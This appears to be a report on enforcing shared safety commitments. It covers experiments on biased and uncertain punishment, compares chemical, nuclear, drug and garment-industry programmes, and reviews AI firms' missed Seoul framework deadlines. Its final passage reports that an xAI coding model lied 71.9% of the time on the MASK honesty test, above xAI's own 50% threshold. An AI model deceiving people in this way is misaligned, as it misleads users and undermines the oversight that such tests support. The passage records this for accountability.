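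Molenmaker, Gross and colleagues (2023) studied favouritism that arose on its own in *Discriminatory punishment undermines the enforcement of group cooperation*. They divided 144 first-year students at Leiden into 36 groups of four. Half the groups had only psychology students or only pedagogy students, and half had two of each. The groups played a version of the contribution game from the Utrecht experiment in which each player gave either all 20 points or nothing. They played 20 rounds with punishment and 20 without.

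| Group | Contributions without punishment | Contributions with punishment | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 63.47% | 80.09% | 16.62 |
| Mixed | 62.71% | 67.18% | 4.47 |

Members of mixed groups punished about as often as members of uniform groups, and still punished non-contributors more than contributors. But they punished students from the other subject 20.21% of the time and students from their own subject 17.71% of the time, whatever the target had contributed, so their stricter treatment of outsiders was not limited to free-riders.

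This gap of 2.5 percentage points supports only limited conclusions. The punishers were anonymous, so their targets couldn't tell whether bias had played a part, and open resentment of favouritism probably doesn't explain the gap. Molenmaker and colleagues also found that punishment in mixed groups depended less on whether the target had contributed. A player who expects punishment either way has less reason to contribute, which may explain much of the result. The researchers assigned students to mixed or uniform groups but didn't assign the bias itself, so something else about mixed groups could also have weakened punishment.

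In two further experiments, the students judged groups they didn't belong to and still punished members from the other subject more often, by 2.38 percentage points in one and 3.81 in the other. The difference almost disappeared when the two subjects were in separate groups. Outsiders can therefore bring their own loyalties to a case even if they gain nothing from the outcome. A coalition that appoints an independent panel should check the panelists' former employers as well as their shareholdings.

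Punishment causes a different problem when the punisher profits from it. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* describes an experiment with 950 people in which one player received $20 and could keep it or split it equally with another. A third player could sometimes take $5 or $10 away from the first. In some versions, the third player received a bonus for punishing, and the first player knew it. The paper reports that these bonuses undermined cooperation. A rival that votes to suspend an AI developer may win some of its customers, so the accused company could reasonably suspect that the rival voted for profit.

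### How much punishment is enough

A coalition can also treat its members alike but rarely carry out the punishments it threatens. *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement* (Sousa, 2010) tested this in Nottingham with 96 people in groups of four. They played ten rounds of the same contribution game, in which each point given returned 0.4 points to every member, but they could give any number of their 20 points. Players could then spend 1 point to take 3 from another player. In some groups, these punishments always took effect. In others, they had an 80% or 20% chance of taking effect, decided by a random draw.

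| Chance that punishments took effect | Average contribution out of 20 | Cost of punishment per player | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.20 | 5.98 | 22.75 |
| 80% | 12.67 | 3.11 | 24.54 |
| 20% | 6.82 | 1.63 | 22.46 |

When punishment had an 80% chance of taking effect, players contributed almost as much as they did when it was certain, and they earned slightly more because they lost less to punishment. At 20%, contributions started at around half of each player's points and then declined. A single draw applied to the whole group, so no player received special treatment. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a low *q* for everyone, which helps separate weak enforcement from unfair enforcement.

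The poor result at 20% is unsurprising given the rules of the game. A player who gives nothing instead of 20 points gains 12 points (20 × 0.6). If the other three give everything, that player's income before punishment is 44 points, which is also the most the others can take away. With a 20% chance of enforcement, the expected loss is therefore at most 8.8 points, less than the gain. At 80%, the group has to take only slightly more than 15 points to make free-riding unprofitable.

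When enforcement was uncertain, the players also assigned fewer punishments overall, even though a punishment that failed to take effect cost them nothing. They aimed more of their punishments at players who had escaped punishment before, which Sousa attributes partly to accumulated anger. Coalition members might similarly stop reporting breaches that they expect the board to ignore, then press for a harsh penalty when a case succeeds.

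Given the result at 80%, a coalition doesn't need to punish every breach, as long as the exceptions don't favour anyone. If weak evidence or a missed deadline occasionally lets members off, whatever their size, all of them still face a high chance of punishment. But if the 80% is an average of 100% for small members and almost nothing for a large one, the threat of punishment gives the large member little reason to comply.

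### What an unpunished breach does to credibility

Outsiders rarely know how a coalition decides its cases, so they have to judge it by the few results they see. Bayes' rule shows how far each result should change their minds. Suppose observers think it equally likely that a coalition is serious or cosmetic, meaning that it exists mainly for show. A serious coalition punishes a visible breach with a probability of 0.8, and a cosmetic one with a probability of 0.1. If a breach then goes unpunished, the probability that the coalition is serious becomes

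(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.18

A serious coalition would let the breach pass with a probability of 0.2 and a cosmetic one with a probability of 0.9, so a single unpunished breach is strong evidence that the coalition is cosmetic.

Punishing a small member does little to restore a coalition's credibility. A coalition that exists for show may still discipline small companies, because it loses little by doing so and looks good. If it does this with probability 0.6, and a serious coalition does so with probability 0.8, observers who see a small member punished should raise their belief that the coalition is serious from 0.5 to only 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.57.

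| What observers see | Probability that the coalition is serious |
|---|---|
| No cases yet | 0.50 |
| It punishes a small member | 0.57 |
| It punishes a large member | 0.89 |
| It spares a large member | 0.18 |
| It spares a large member and punishes a small one | 0.23 |

After sparing one large member, the coalition would have to punish six small ones before observers again thought it more likely to be serious than not. Punishing one large member would be enough, raising the probability they assign to the coalition being serious from 0.18 to 0.64. A coalition therefore gains the most credibility by punishing large members, even though it is most tempted to spare them.

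Secrecy weakens these signals. Suppose a serious coalition imposes half of its penalties in private, and observers know this. When they see no response to a breach, their belief that the coalition is serious falls only to 0.40, because it may have imposed a private penalty. This protects a serious coalition from unfair suspicion, but it also lets a cosmetic one claim to have acted in private. If coalitions announced each penalty, even without the technical details, observers could tell the two apart much sooner.

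A serious coalition should clear a company if nobody can show that it did anything wrong, so an acquittal with published reasons is weaker evidence of favouritism than silence. Who imposes the penalty also matters. Li and Mifune (2023), in *Punishment in the public goods game is evaluated negatively*, note that earlier experiments found that people tend to think badly of punishers who belong to the group but well of third-party punishers. A fair penalty from a board of rivals may therefore earn the coalition less trust than the same penalty from a panel of outsiders.

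Lost credibility can then weaken deterrence. Suppose a serious coalition punishes 80% of known breaches, an unserious one punishes 10%, and members start out 90% sure that theirs is serious. They expect it to punish a known breach with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. If half of all breaches are detected and the penalty is 30, the expected loss from a breach is 10.95, so a member that could gain 10 complies. After one known breach goes unpunished, members are only 67% sure that the coalition is serious. The expected loss falls to 8.5, and the same member cheats.

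Members and outsiders may learn different lessons from the same case of uneven enforcement. A small company that sees Google escape a penalty may conclude that the coalition favours Google and would still punish smaller members. It might then keep complying out of fear, while legislators and customers stop trusting the commitment. High compliance among small members is therefore poor evidence that a coalition has kept its credibility.

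Other members also have to hear about a case before it can affect them. Hertie School's *Contagious compliance* describes research on how information about enforcement spreads among friends, neighbours and co-workers, so that action against some people changes the behaviour of others. Staff move between AI companies and read the same trade press, so news of a public penalty would probably reach every member within a day, while news of a private one might reach them as a rumour.

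### From students to companies

The deterrence calculations probably apply to companies better than the fairness experiments do. Lawyers and compliance staff can estimate the chance of a penalty and advise a board to act on it, whereas a student in an experiment has a few minutes to decide. But the people who decide may have different interests from the company. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch date may skip a test even if the company expects to lose by it.

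Customers, journalists and regulators may respond when a company breaks a public promise, while nobody outside the laboratory learns what a student contributed. In the first example, a large member expected the coalition to punish only 20% of its known breaches. It would still comply if each breach that came to light also cost it more than 14 in lost business. Large companies attract more attention, so outside pressure may partly make up for a lenient coalition, but not if the coalition keeps the breach secret.

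A sense of belonging is the hardest mechanism to transfer to companies, because a company can't feel excluded, although its executives can. A small developer might send less senior people to meetings or share less information if its executives think the coalition exists to protect the leading developers. Expectations about rivals seem a better guide to what companies will do. A board that sees the coalition leave a rival's violation unpunished has reason to expect more cheating from that rival, whether or not anyone on the board feels insulted.

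Companies can also leave a coalition or never join. *Optimal Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) analyses companies that can comply with a rule, break it, or stay out of the regulated activity, under regulators that reward good records as well as punish breaches. The largest possible penalty may then no longer be the best one. Similarly, a small company that expects a voluntary coalition to treat it more harshly than its rivals can decline to sign. Members' compliance would then look better than the whole industry's, because the companies with most to fear from enforcement would be outside the coalition.

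Differences in power may make it risky for companies to punish one another directly. *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) paired strong players with weak ones in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Cheating players were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Punishing them as well brought no further benefit, and in some circumstances it made them more likely to cheat again and retaliate. The game had only two players, so nobody else could share the burden of punishing or judge who was in the right, as a coalition's panel could.

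The Lyon experiment offers some evidence that behaviour in such games resembles behaviour outside them. The researchers checked whether participants had a valid ticket for their real journey and asked how often they travelled without one. Real fare-dodgers cheated more in the game than other passengers. But fare-dodging in Lyon was an individual decision about a €1.70 ticket, while a decision to skip safety tests before a major release would involve many more people and much higher stakes.

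The number of cases also differs. Sousa's players had ten rounds to learn how often punishments took effect, and the Leiden students had twenty. A coalition of six AI developers might handle one or two serious breaches a year, so members and outsiders would have to judge it on very little evidence. A single lenient decision could shape its reputation for years, even if the panel had made an honest mistake.

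The size of the bias in Leiden is a poor guide to its size among companies. Molenmaker and colleagues point out that their psychology and pedagogy students were much alike and had no history of conflict, and suggest that groups with such a history might discriminate more. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and some own shares in one another.

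## Chemical, nuclear, drug and garment industry programmes compared

Older industries have run shared safety programmes for decades. Four of these programmes differ mainly in how their rules are enforced. The American chemical industry's programme began with almost no means of enforcement. American nuclear operators faced a regulator that could close their plants and an insurer that read their inspection reports. British drug companies answer to a code authority that their own trade association set up. Clothing brands that bought from factories in Bangladesh signed a contract that trade unions could enforce against them.

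### Chemicals: a code without penalties

The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

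Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but none of them set a limit on emissions. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and left the amount to each company. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but it had expelled none when King and Lenox wrote.

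The association did put some private pressure on slow members. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, at first only a consultant knew how individual members were doing. In 1996 the association's board decided to give the names of slow members to one of its committees, and board members and staff then urged those companies to do more. Some reportedly resigned. Resignation under pressure removes a bad member as effectively as expulsion, but it leaves no finding or stated reason to compare with other cases.

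King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the emissions that 3,606 American chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, had to report to the Environmental Protection Agency between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction.

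In King and Lenox's main regressions, members improved on this score more slowly than non-members, but the difference was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation in companies' yearly changes. The difference was no longer statistically significant in a fixed-effects model, which compares each company with itself over time and so removes any lasting differences between companies. But such a model can estimate the programme's effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did.

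The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the same years. The timing suggests that the programme was not directly responsible, though an association could easily claim credit for it. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly, by turning critics' attention to the companies outside it.

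The association still reports results this way. 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program* credits the programme, which had more than 150 participating companies in 2023, with fewer injuries and lower emissions of certain kinds. Without figures for similar companies outside the programme, nobody can tell how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

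### Why membership is hard to evaluate

Companies chose whether to join, and King and Lenox found that those that did were already larger and better known, with plants that were dirtier than others of the same size and type. Dirty companies had the most to learn from the programme, but they also stood to benefit most from its reputation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that members cut their emissions by 3% a year and non-members by 5%. This gap could appear whether the programme helped or harmed its members' performance. If members joined because their plants were hard to clean up, and would have managed only 2% without the programme, it helped. But it slowed their cuts if they would otherwise have managed 5%.

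Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to avoid this problem by looking at companies with several plants. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care, which then also covers its plant in Louisiana. The pressure in New Jersey shouldn't affect pollution in Louisiana in any other way, so a change in Louisiana probably comes from the programme. The method would mislead if Dow copied the cleaner technology from the New Jersey plant to the Louisiana one.

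The version published in 2013 found that membership raised a plant's pollution intensity, roughly its pollution per employee, by 15.1%. Pollution from all plants in the sample fell by about 4% a year from 1988 to 2001, so the increase cancelled several years of progress. An earlier version with fewer plants found no reduction on average, and an increase of 7% to 9% in toxic air pollution in some of its tests. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that membership made the average plant cleaner.

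The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a very different result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, suggested that membership prevented 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller figure is a real benefit, although the programme expelled nobody.

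The contrast probably arises because an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours. A shared code can work without penalties when members mostly learn from it how to do what is already in their interest. AI companies have a similar interest in stopping thieves from copying their models, but less in preventing harm to strangers.

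### What outside auditors changed

In 2002 the association decided that independent auditors would have to certify every member. According to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), certification began in 2005, every member had to complete its first audit by the end of 2007, and each has to renew its certificate every three years. The auditors visit headquarters and plants to check that the company has a system for setting goals and measuring progress, but they don't require any particular level of emissions.

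The older system had been much weaker. Reviews were voluntary, the review team included managers from other chemical companies, and the company under review decided who could see the report. Outsiders found it hard to learn much. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that a campaign group telephoned 192 member facilities in 1992 with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered all nine questions.

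The new audits seem to have changed little. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared emissions from members' plants with those from other plants before and after certification began, and found no statistically discernible effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. The audits may still have brought a modest improvement that was too small for the data to show.

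One explanation is the lack of a believable penalty. Audits raise the chance that a breach is detected (*d*), but that deters nobody if the chance of punishment (*q*) is zero. A member without a certificate could in theory lose its membership, but critics doubted the association would expel anyone, since it had never done so.

The audits may also have looked at the wrong thing, since a company can have an orderly system for setting goals and still set weak ones. It is also unclear how much the programme could still add, because by 2002 government rules covered 75% of its original activities, up from 13% in 1988. On accidents, the 2014 draft by Li and colleagues suggests that plants may already have been following the safety rules out of self-interest.

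Audits of management systems do seem to help in some settings. The 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues cites two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, in which certified plants reduced their pollution more than others did. But those plants chose to be certified, whereas members of Responsible Care had to be, and companies that volunteer may be the ones that would have improved anyway.

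The National Association of Chemical Distributors, a smaller trade association in the same industry, was much stricter. According to Nash, it suspended several members that missed its first self-assessment deadline in 1992, all of which later met the requirement and rejoined. It expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to take part in a review of their policies, and nine more after 1998 for refusing an on-site audit.

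The distributors' association had a commercial reason to be strict. Its members depended on chemical manufacturers, who could stop supplying a distributor that handled their products badly, and a common audit spared the distributors a separate inspection by each supplier. The breaches were also easy to judge. An association can tell whether a company refused an audit without a technical panel, so it can treat such cases alike. However, this association kept secret the names of the companies it removed. Nash found no studies of whether its code made chemical handling safer.

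### Nuclear power: inspectors with a regulator behind them

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) was the first in-depth account of how the industry changed afterwards. The operators were hostages in the sense that another serious accident at any one plant could have turned the public against all of them.

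INPO inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other operators, and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It reports the rating privately to the company's chief executive. INPO's president also showed the chief executives one another's ratings at a closed annual meeting.

INPO had no power to fine a company or close a plant, but the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could do both. Insurers added financial pressure. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, for example, would cover the Philadelphia Electric Company only if the company had INPO send the insurer a copy of every evaluation of its nuclear units.

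Philadelphia Electric's plant at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania, was one of INPO's hardest cases. Most of the details come from a letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's board in January 1988. The company's president forwarded it to the NRC with a covering letter (Austin, 1988).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO inspectors find declining performance and warn the chief executive |
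| December 1985 | INPO gives the plant its lowest rating, 5 |
| April 1986 | Pate meets the chief executive privately after an error with the reactor's control rods |
| June 1986 | The NRC criticizes the management and imposes a penalty |
| October 1986 | INPO inspects again and raises the rating to 4 |
| March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut down |
| September 1987 | INPO inspects again and lowers the rating to 5 |
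| January 1988 | Pate writes to the board and asks the company to show his letter to the NRC and the insurer |
| April 1989 | The NRC votes to let the plant restart |

INPO's inspectors noticed the problem more than two years before the shutdown. In January 1986 Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low". The *Peach Bottom Chronology*, compiled by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, counts 431 shortfalls from the inspection behind that letter, 141 of them involving staff performance.

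Austin wrote that the company had tackled the problems "aggressively" since 1984. It had drawn up two improvement plans and reorganized its management, but he conceded that this had not changed attitudes at the plant. Pate is harsher, describing managers who were defensive from the top down and who played down or ignored whatever inspectors told them.

Whistleblowers prompted the shutdown. In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to help make the control-room crews more professional. The engineers reported the operators' behaviour on shift to managers, then went to the NRC when the managers took no effective action. The main charge was that operators slept on duty. In the company's own interviews, witnesses also described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

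This differs from the usual account of how INPO's power worked. King and Lenox write that INPO twice revealed its assessments to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. But at Peach Bottom, the NRC had closed the plant more than nine months before Pate asked the company to share his letter. INPO had spent those two years writing to and meeting the chief executive, and might have continued if the engineers had kept quiet.

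Even after the shutdown, the company resisted INPO. In October 1987, when INPO's team presented another list of problems, the chief executive asked why they were telling him this when the company had just reorganized. In December, the company refused to show INPO its interviews with staff, and gave way only after a long phone call in which Pate insisted that a safety organization had a right to the facts.

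Pate also objected to how the company had handed out punishment. It had removed operators, shift supervisors and the plant manager from their jobs but had apparently held nobody at headquarters responsible, although Pate thought the problems had started there. He warned that operators across the country would conclude that the company had used its staff as scapegoats. He expected this selective sanctioning within a single company to damage compliance at other plants.

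In 1988 the NRC's chairman, Zech, wrote that the plant could restart only after substantial changes at all levels of the company. The chief executive and the president had both left their posts by the time the plant restarted.

The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. That is about 1,250 times the $200,000 penalty the NRC imposed in June 1986, nine months before it closed the plant. The company could ignore a small fine and a bad rating, but not a closed power station. This fits the theory of rising penalties, except that the jump between steps was enormous.

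Rees considered INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, but his evidence is a history of the industry without a comparison group. Such a group is hard to find because, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out, nearly all the companies in a concentrated industry tend to join a programme like this at the same time. The NRC was also changing its own rules after Three Mile Island, so plants might have become safer without INPO.

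It is even harder to judge whether INPO treated its members alike. It rated every plant on the same scale but kept the ratings secret, so outsiders could not check whether it gave a large operator more time than a small one. King and Lenox add that regulation limited competition between the operators. A nuclear plant could share its best safety methods without losing customers to another plant, which is much less true of AI companies.

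### British drug companies: a code authority that suspends large members

The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) has had a code on the promotion of medicines since 1958. In 1993 it set up a separate body, the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority, to run the code at arm's length. The code mostly covers advertising, hospitality and payments to doctors, which affect patients by influencing what doctors prescribe.

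Anyone can complain to the authority, including doctors, rival companies and anonymous employees. A panel rules on the complaint, and either side can appeal to a board chaired by an independent lawyer. The authority then publishes a case report that names the company and gives the reasons for the decision.

A company that breaks the code must pay a charge of a few thousand pounds and promise in writing to stop. In more serious cases the authority can audit the company, reprimand it publicly or require it to publish a correction. The worst cases go to the ABPI's board, which can suspend or expel the company. The government's medicines regulator enforces the law on drug advertising and can deal with companies that refuse to accept the authority's rulings.

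Members are less likely to wait for one another to act when rivals can file complaints. A drug company that forces a competitor to withdraw a misleading advertisement protects its own sales, so it has a reason to complain even if nobody else does. But companies may mostly report the breaches that cost them money.

The ABPI has suspended several large companies. It suspended Abbott for six months in 2006 over hospitality that included greyhound racing and a visit to a lap-dancing club, and Roche for six months in 2008 over its dealings with private slimming clinics. In 2016 it suspended Astellas for a year after the company misled the authority about a meeting with doctors in Milan. It added a second year in 2017, when further failings came to light.

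In March 2023 it suspended Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes and obesity drugs, for two years. The company had paid for weight-management training for health professionals, which another firm advertised on LinkedIn. The training favoured the company's drug Saxenda, and the advertisements did not make its role clear enough. The authority's panel treated the whole arrangement as a large, disguised promotional campaign.

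By the earlier calculation, an association should hesitate to punish a member of that size. The ABPI probably found punishment easier because it has dozens of members and can manage without any one member's fees. A company that left in protest would also still face the government regulator and lose its say in the association's dealings with ministers. The Frontier Model Forum has only six members, and they face no regulator of this kind in the United States.

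These suspensions show that size alone doesn't protect a company in Britain, but we would need to compare similar breaches by companies of different sizes to tell whether the ABPI treats large and small companies alike. The suspensions ranged from six months to two years for different kinds of misconduct, so the longer ones could reflect worse breaches or a stricter board. The charges are flat, so they weigh more heavily on small companies.

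Breaches also recur. Astellas is the clearest example, because its problems continued during its suspension, but many of the same large companies appear in the authority's published reports year after year. This may be partly because big companies run more campaigns and have more rivals watching them. It may also be because the penalties are mild. A suspended company can still sell medicines, and Novo Nordisk launched Wegovy, its best-known weight-loss drug, in Britain less than six months into its suspension.

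### Bangladesh: a contract that unions could enforce

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Western brands had relied for years on their own codes of conduct and auditors they paid themselves, which had not prevented the disaster. Within weeks, a group of brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. More than 200 companies eventually joined, and the agreement covered about 1,600 factories.

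The Bangladesh Accord was a five-year contract. The brands paid for independent engineers to inspect the factories, and the largest buyers paid fees of up to $500,000 a year. The brands also promised to make their suppliers carry out the repairs, and to agree prices or other terms that would let the factories afford them.

A factory that fell behind on its repairs first received a formal notice, then a warning, and finally lost its business with every brand in the agreement. This last sanction was a serious threat because a factory cut off by only one brand could have replaced the orders by selling to another. The inspection results were public, as were the names of the factories that the brands had to drop.

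The sanction for brands was arbitration. A dispute went first to a committee with equal numbers of union and company members and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. Either side could then take it to arbitrators, whose decisions were binding and could be enforced by national courts.

The two union federations used this clause in 2016 to bring cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They argued that the brands had not made their suppliers complete repairs by the deadlines or helped to make the repairs affordable. In 2017 the arbitrators ruled that the cases could go ahead, and both brands then settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories.

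The unions could enforce the contract, so the brands didn't have to rely on complaints from one another or risk an antitrust case by jointly punishing a competitor. The unions had members in the factories, and because they didn't sell clothes, they could bring a case without fear of losing a business partner, although they still had to pay their lawyers.

Arbitration was slow, however. The settlements came in December 2017 and January 2018, only months before the five-year agreement expired. The two cases ended without a ruling on whether the brands had broken the agreement, so other brands learned little about what counted as a breach.

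The Bangladesh Accord also treated factories and brands differently. Factories that missed deadlines lost orders and reputation, and anyone could look them up. The two brands accused of letting such deadlines pass paid for repairs, but their names stayed out of the public record of the arbitration. Factories and brands had made different promises, so this isn't strictly unequal treatment of like breaches, but the brands were the more powerful party and got more privacy.

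By the end of its five-year term, the organization running the Bangladesh Accord reported that factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in their first inspections. A rival programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, reported an even higher rate by the end of 2018, although the North American companies that set it up, such as Walmart and Gap, had not given unions the right to take them to arbitration. Both programmes inspected factories, published results and cut off suppliers that refused repairs, so these features may have mattered more to the factories than the Accord's arbitration clause.

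### How the four compare

| Programme | Monitor | Sanctions used | Outside backing | Consistency | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | The companies; outside auditors from 2005 | Private pressure; no expulsions by 2000 | None behind the code itself | Unknown, since the pressure was private | No cut in pollution found; fewer accidents in the early years; no discernible effect from audits |
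| INPO | Inspectors, including staff from other operators | Low ratings, warnings to executives and the board, a letter for the regulator | NRC and insurers | Same scale for all, but secret ratings | Rees reports large gains, without a comparison group |
| British drug code | A code authority that acts on complaints | Charges, audits, public reports, suspensions | Medicines regulator | Large companies suspended; treatment of small ones not compared | Not isolated; breaches recur |
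| Bangladesh Accord | Independent engineers | Loss of orders for factories; two settlements with brands | Binding arbitration | Factories named, brands anonymous | About 85% of first hazards fixed; a rival programme reported more |

The evidence can't show that results improve as the backing gets stronger, although the table may suggest it. Only Responsible Care, the weakest of the four, left enough companies outside for researchers to compare members with similar non-members. The results of INPO and the Bangladesh Accord might look less impressive if researchers could test them as strictly.

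The programmes also measured different things, such as repaired fire doors in Dhaka, pounds of arsenic and misleading advertisements, which have no common scale. A high repair rate does not show whether a penalty would have cut pollution. The hazards also differ in whom they harm, which seems to have mattered a great deal in the chemical industry.

The nuclear operators and clothing brands accepted outside enforcement after disasters that frightened their customers and governments, and the same fear might have led them to improve under a weaker scheme. A disaster doesn't by itself produce strong enforcement, though, since the chemical industry still chose self-assessment after Bhopal.

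The closest any of these industries came to an experiment was in 2005, when the chemical association moved to outside auditors. This improved monitoring but left penalties largely unchanged. None of the four programmes raised penalties while leaving monitoring alone, so an AI coalition that added a real penalty to an existing audit system would be testing something these industries never tried.

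## How breaches by AI companies have been handled

AI companies have made shared safety commitments only since 2023, so the record of alleged breaches is short, and most of it consists of unresolved disputes. Companies' own documents clearly show a few breaches, such as missed deadlines. More often, the company and its critics disagree about what the commitment covered. Some companies also revised a commitment before doing something that would have breached the original version.

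*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a test of accountability that helps to sort these cases. Outsiders must be able to see what the company did, a competent body must be able to make the company justify it, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Before 2026, outsiders could often see what a company had done, but the arguments took place in newspapers instead of before a competent body, and nobody could impose consequences.

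The earliest complaints concerned the 2023 White House commitments. A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments named that test. Meta replied that it tested its models for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying. That may be a reasonable substitute, but there was no body to decide whether it was acceptable.

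### The Seoul deadline

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep the risks below them. If a company could not reduce the risks enough, it promised "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy the model at all.

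The signatories also promised to be open about how they carried this out, except for some sensitive commercial information. They said they would explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders took part in assessing their models.

The promise to publish by the deadline is the easiest of these to check, because anyone can look for the document. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from soon after the deadline, includes frameworks from ten of the original 16 companies, counting a draft from xAI. The ten include all six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the companies that Wang and colleagues had found scored highest on the 2023 commitments. Of the other six, IBM had summarized its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, an Emirati laboratory, had published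 nothing.

Every signatory promised a framework, so a missing one is about as close to a proven breach as this record gets. Some of the six could say that they had no frontier model, which the commitments define as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models, but there was no exception for companies with less advanced models. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published policies, and none of the six was among them.

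No government appears to have punished the six companies. The update history of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page has only two entries, one for its publication and one for the addition of signatories three days before the deadline.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, was stricter than METR. It concluded that ten of the 16 companies had failed to fulfil every part of the promise, including Meta, which had published a framework. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic.

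A company could also meet the deadline with a document that committed it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The companies had never promised to meet those criteria, so a low score isn't a breach. The wording is a bigger problem for enforcement, because most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which lets a company keep its promise without pausing.

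Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. The companies could therefore have promised much more without inventing practices of their own.

### xAI's late framework

xAI's draft of February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter rules, but xAI's own documents confirm the main dates. The company set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version and missed it, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported at the time. In July it released Grok 4, its most capable model, without a safety report. Fortune (2025) quoted Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who called this "reckless".

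xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) finally appeared on 20 August, 191 days after the Seoul deadline. The delay is a proven breach. It would have been a good case for a mild first sanction, because the company had missed a fixed date and then repaired the lapse. xAI did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, however, so no coalition had a membership to suspend.

Gallagher reports that xAI promised in its new framework not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models say things they have reason to believe are false. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said that the threshold did not apply because the model was for writing code. Gallagher objects that a model that writes and runs code on its own may be more dangerous if it deceives people.

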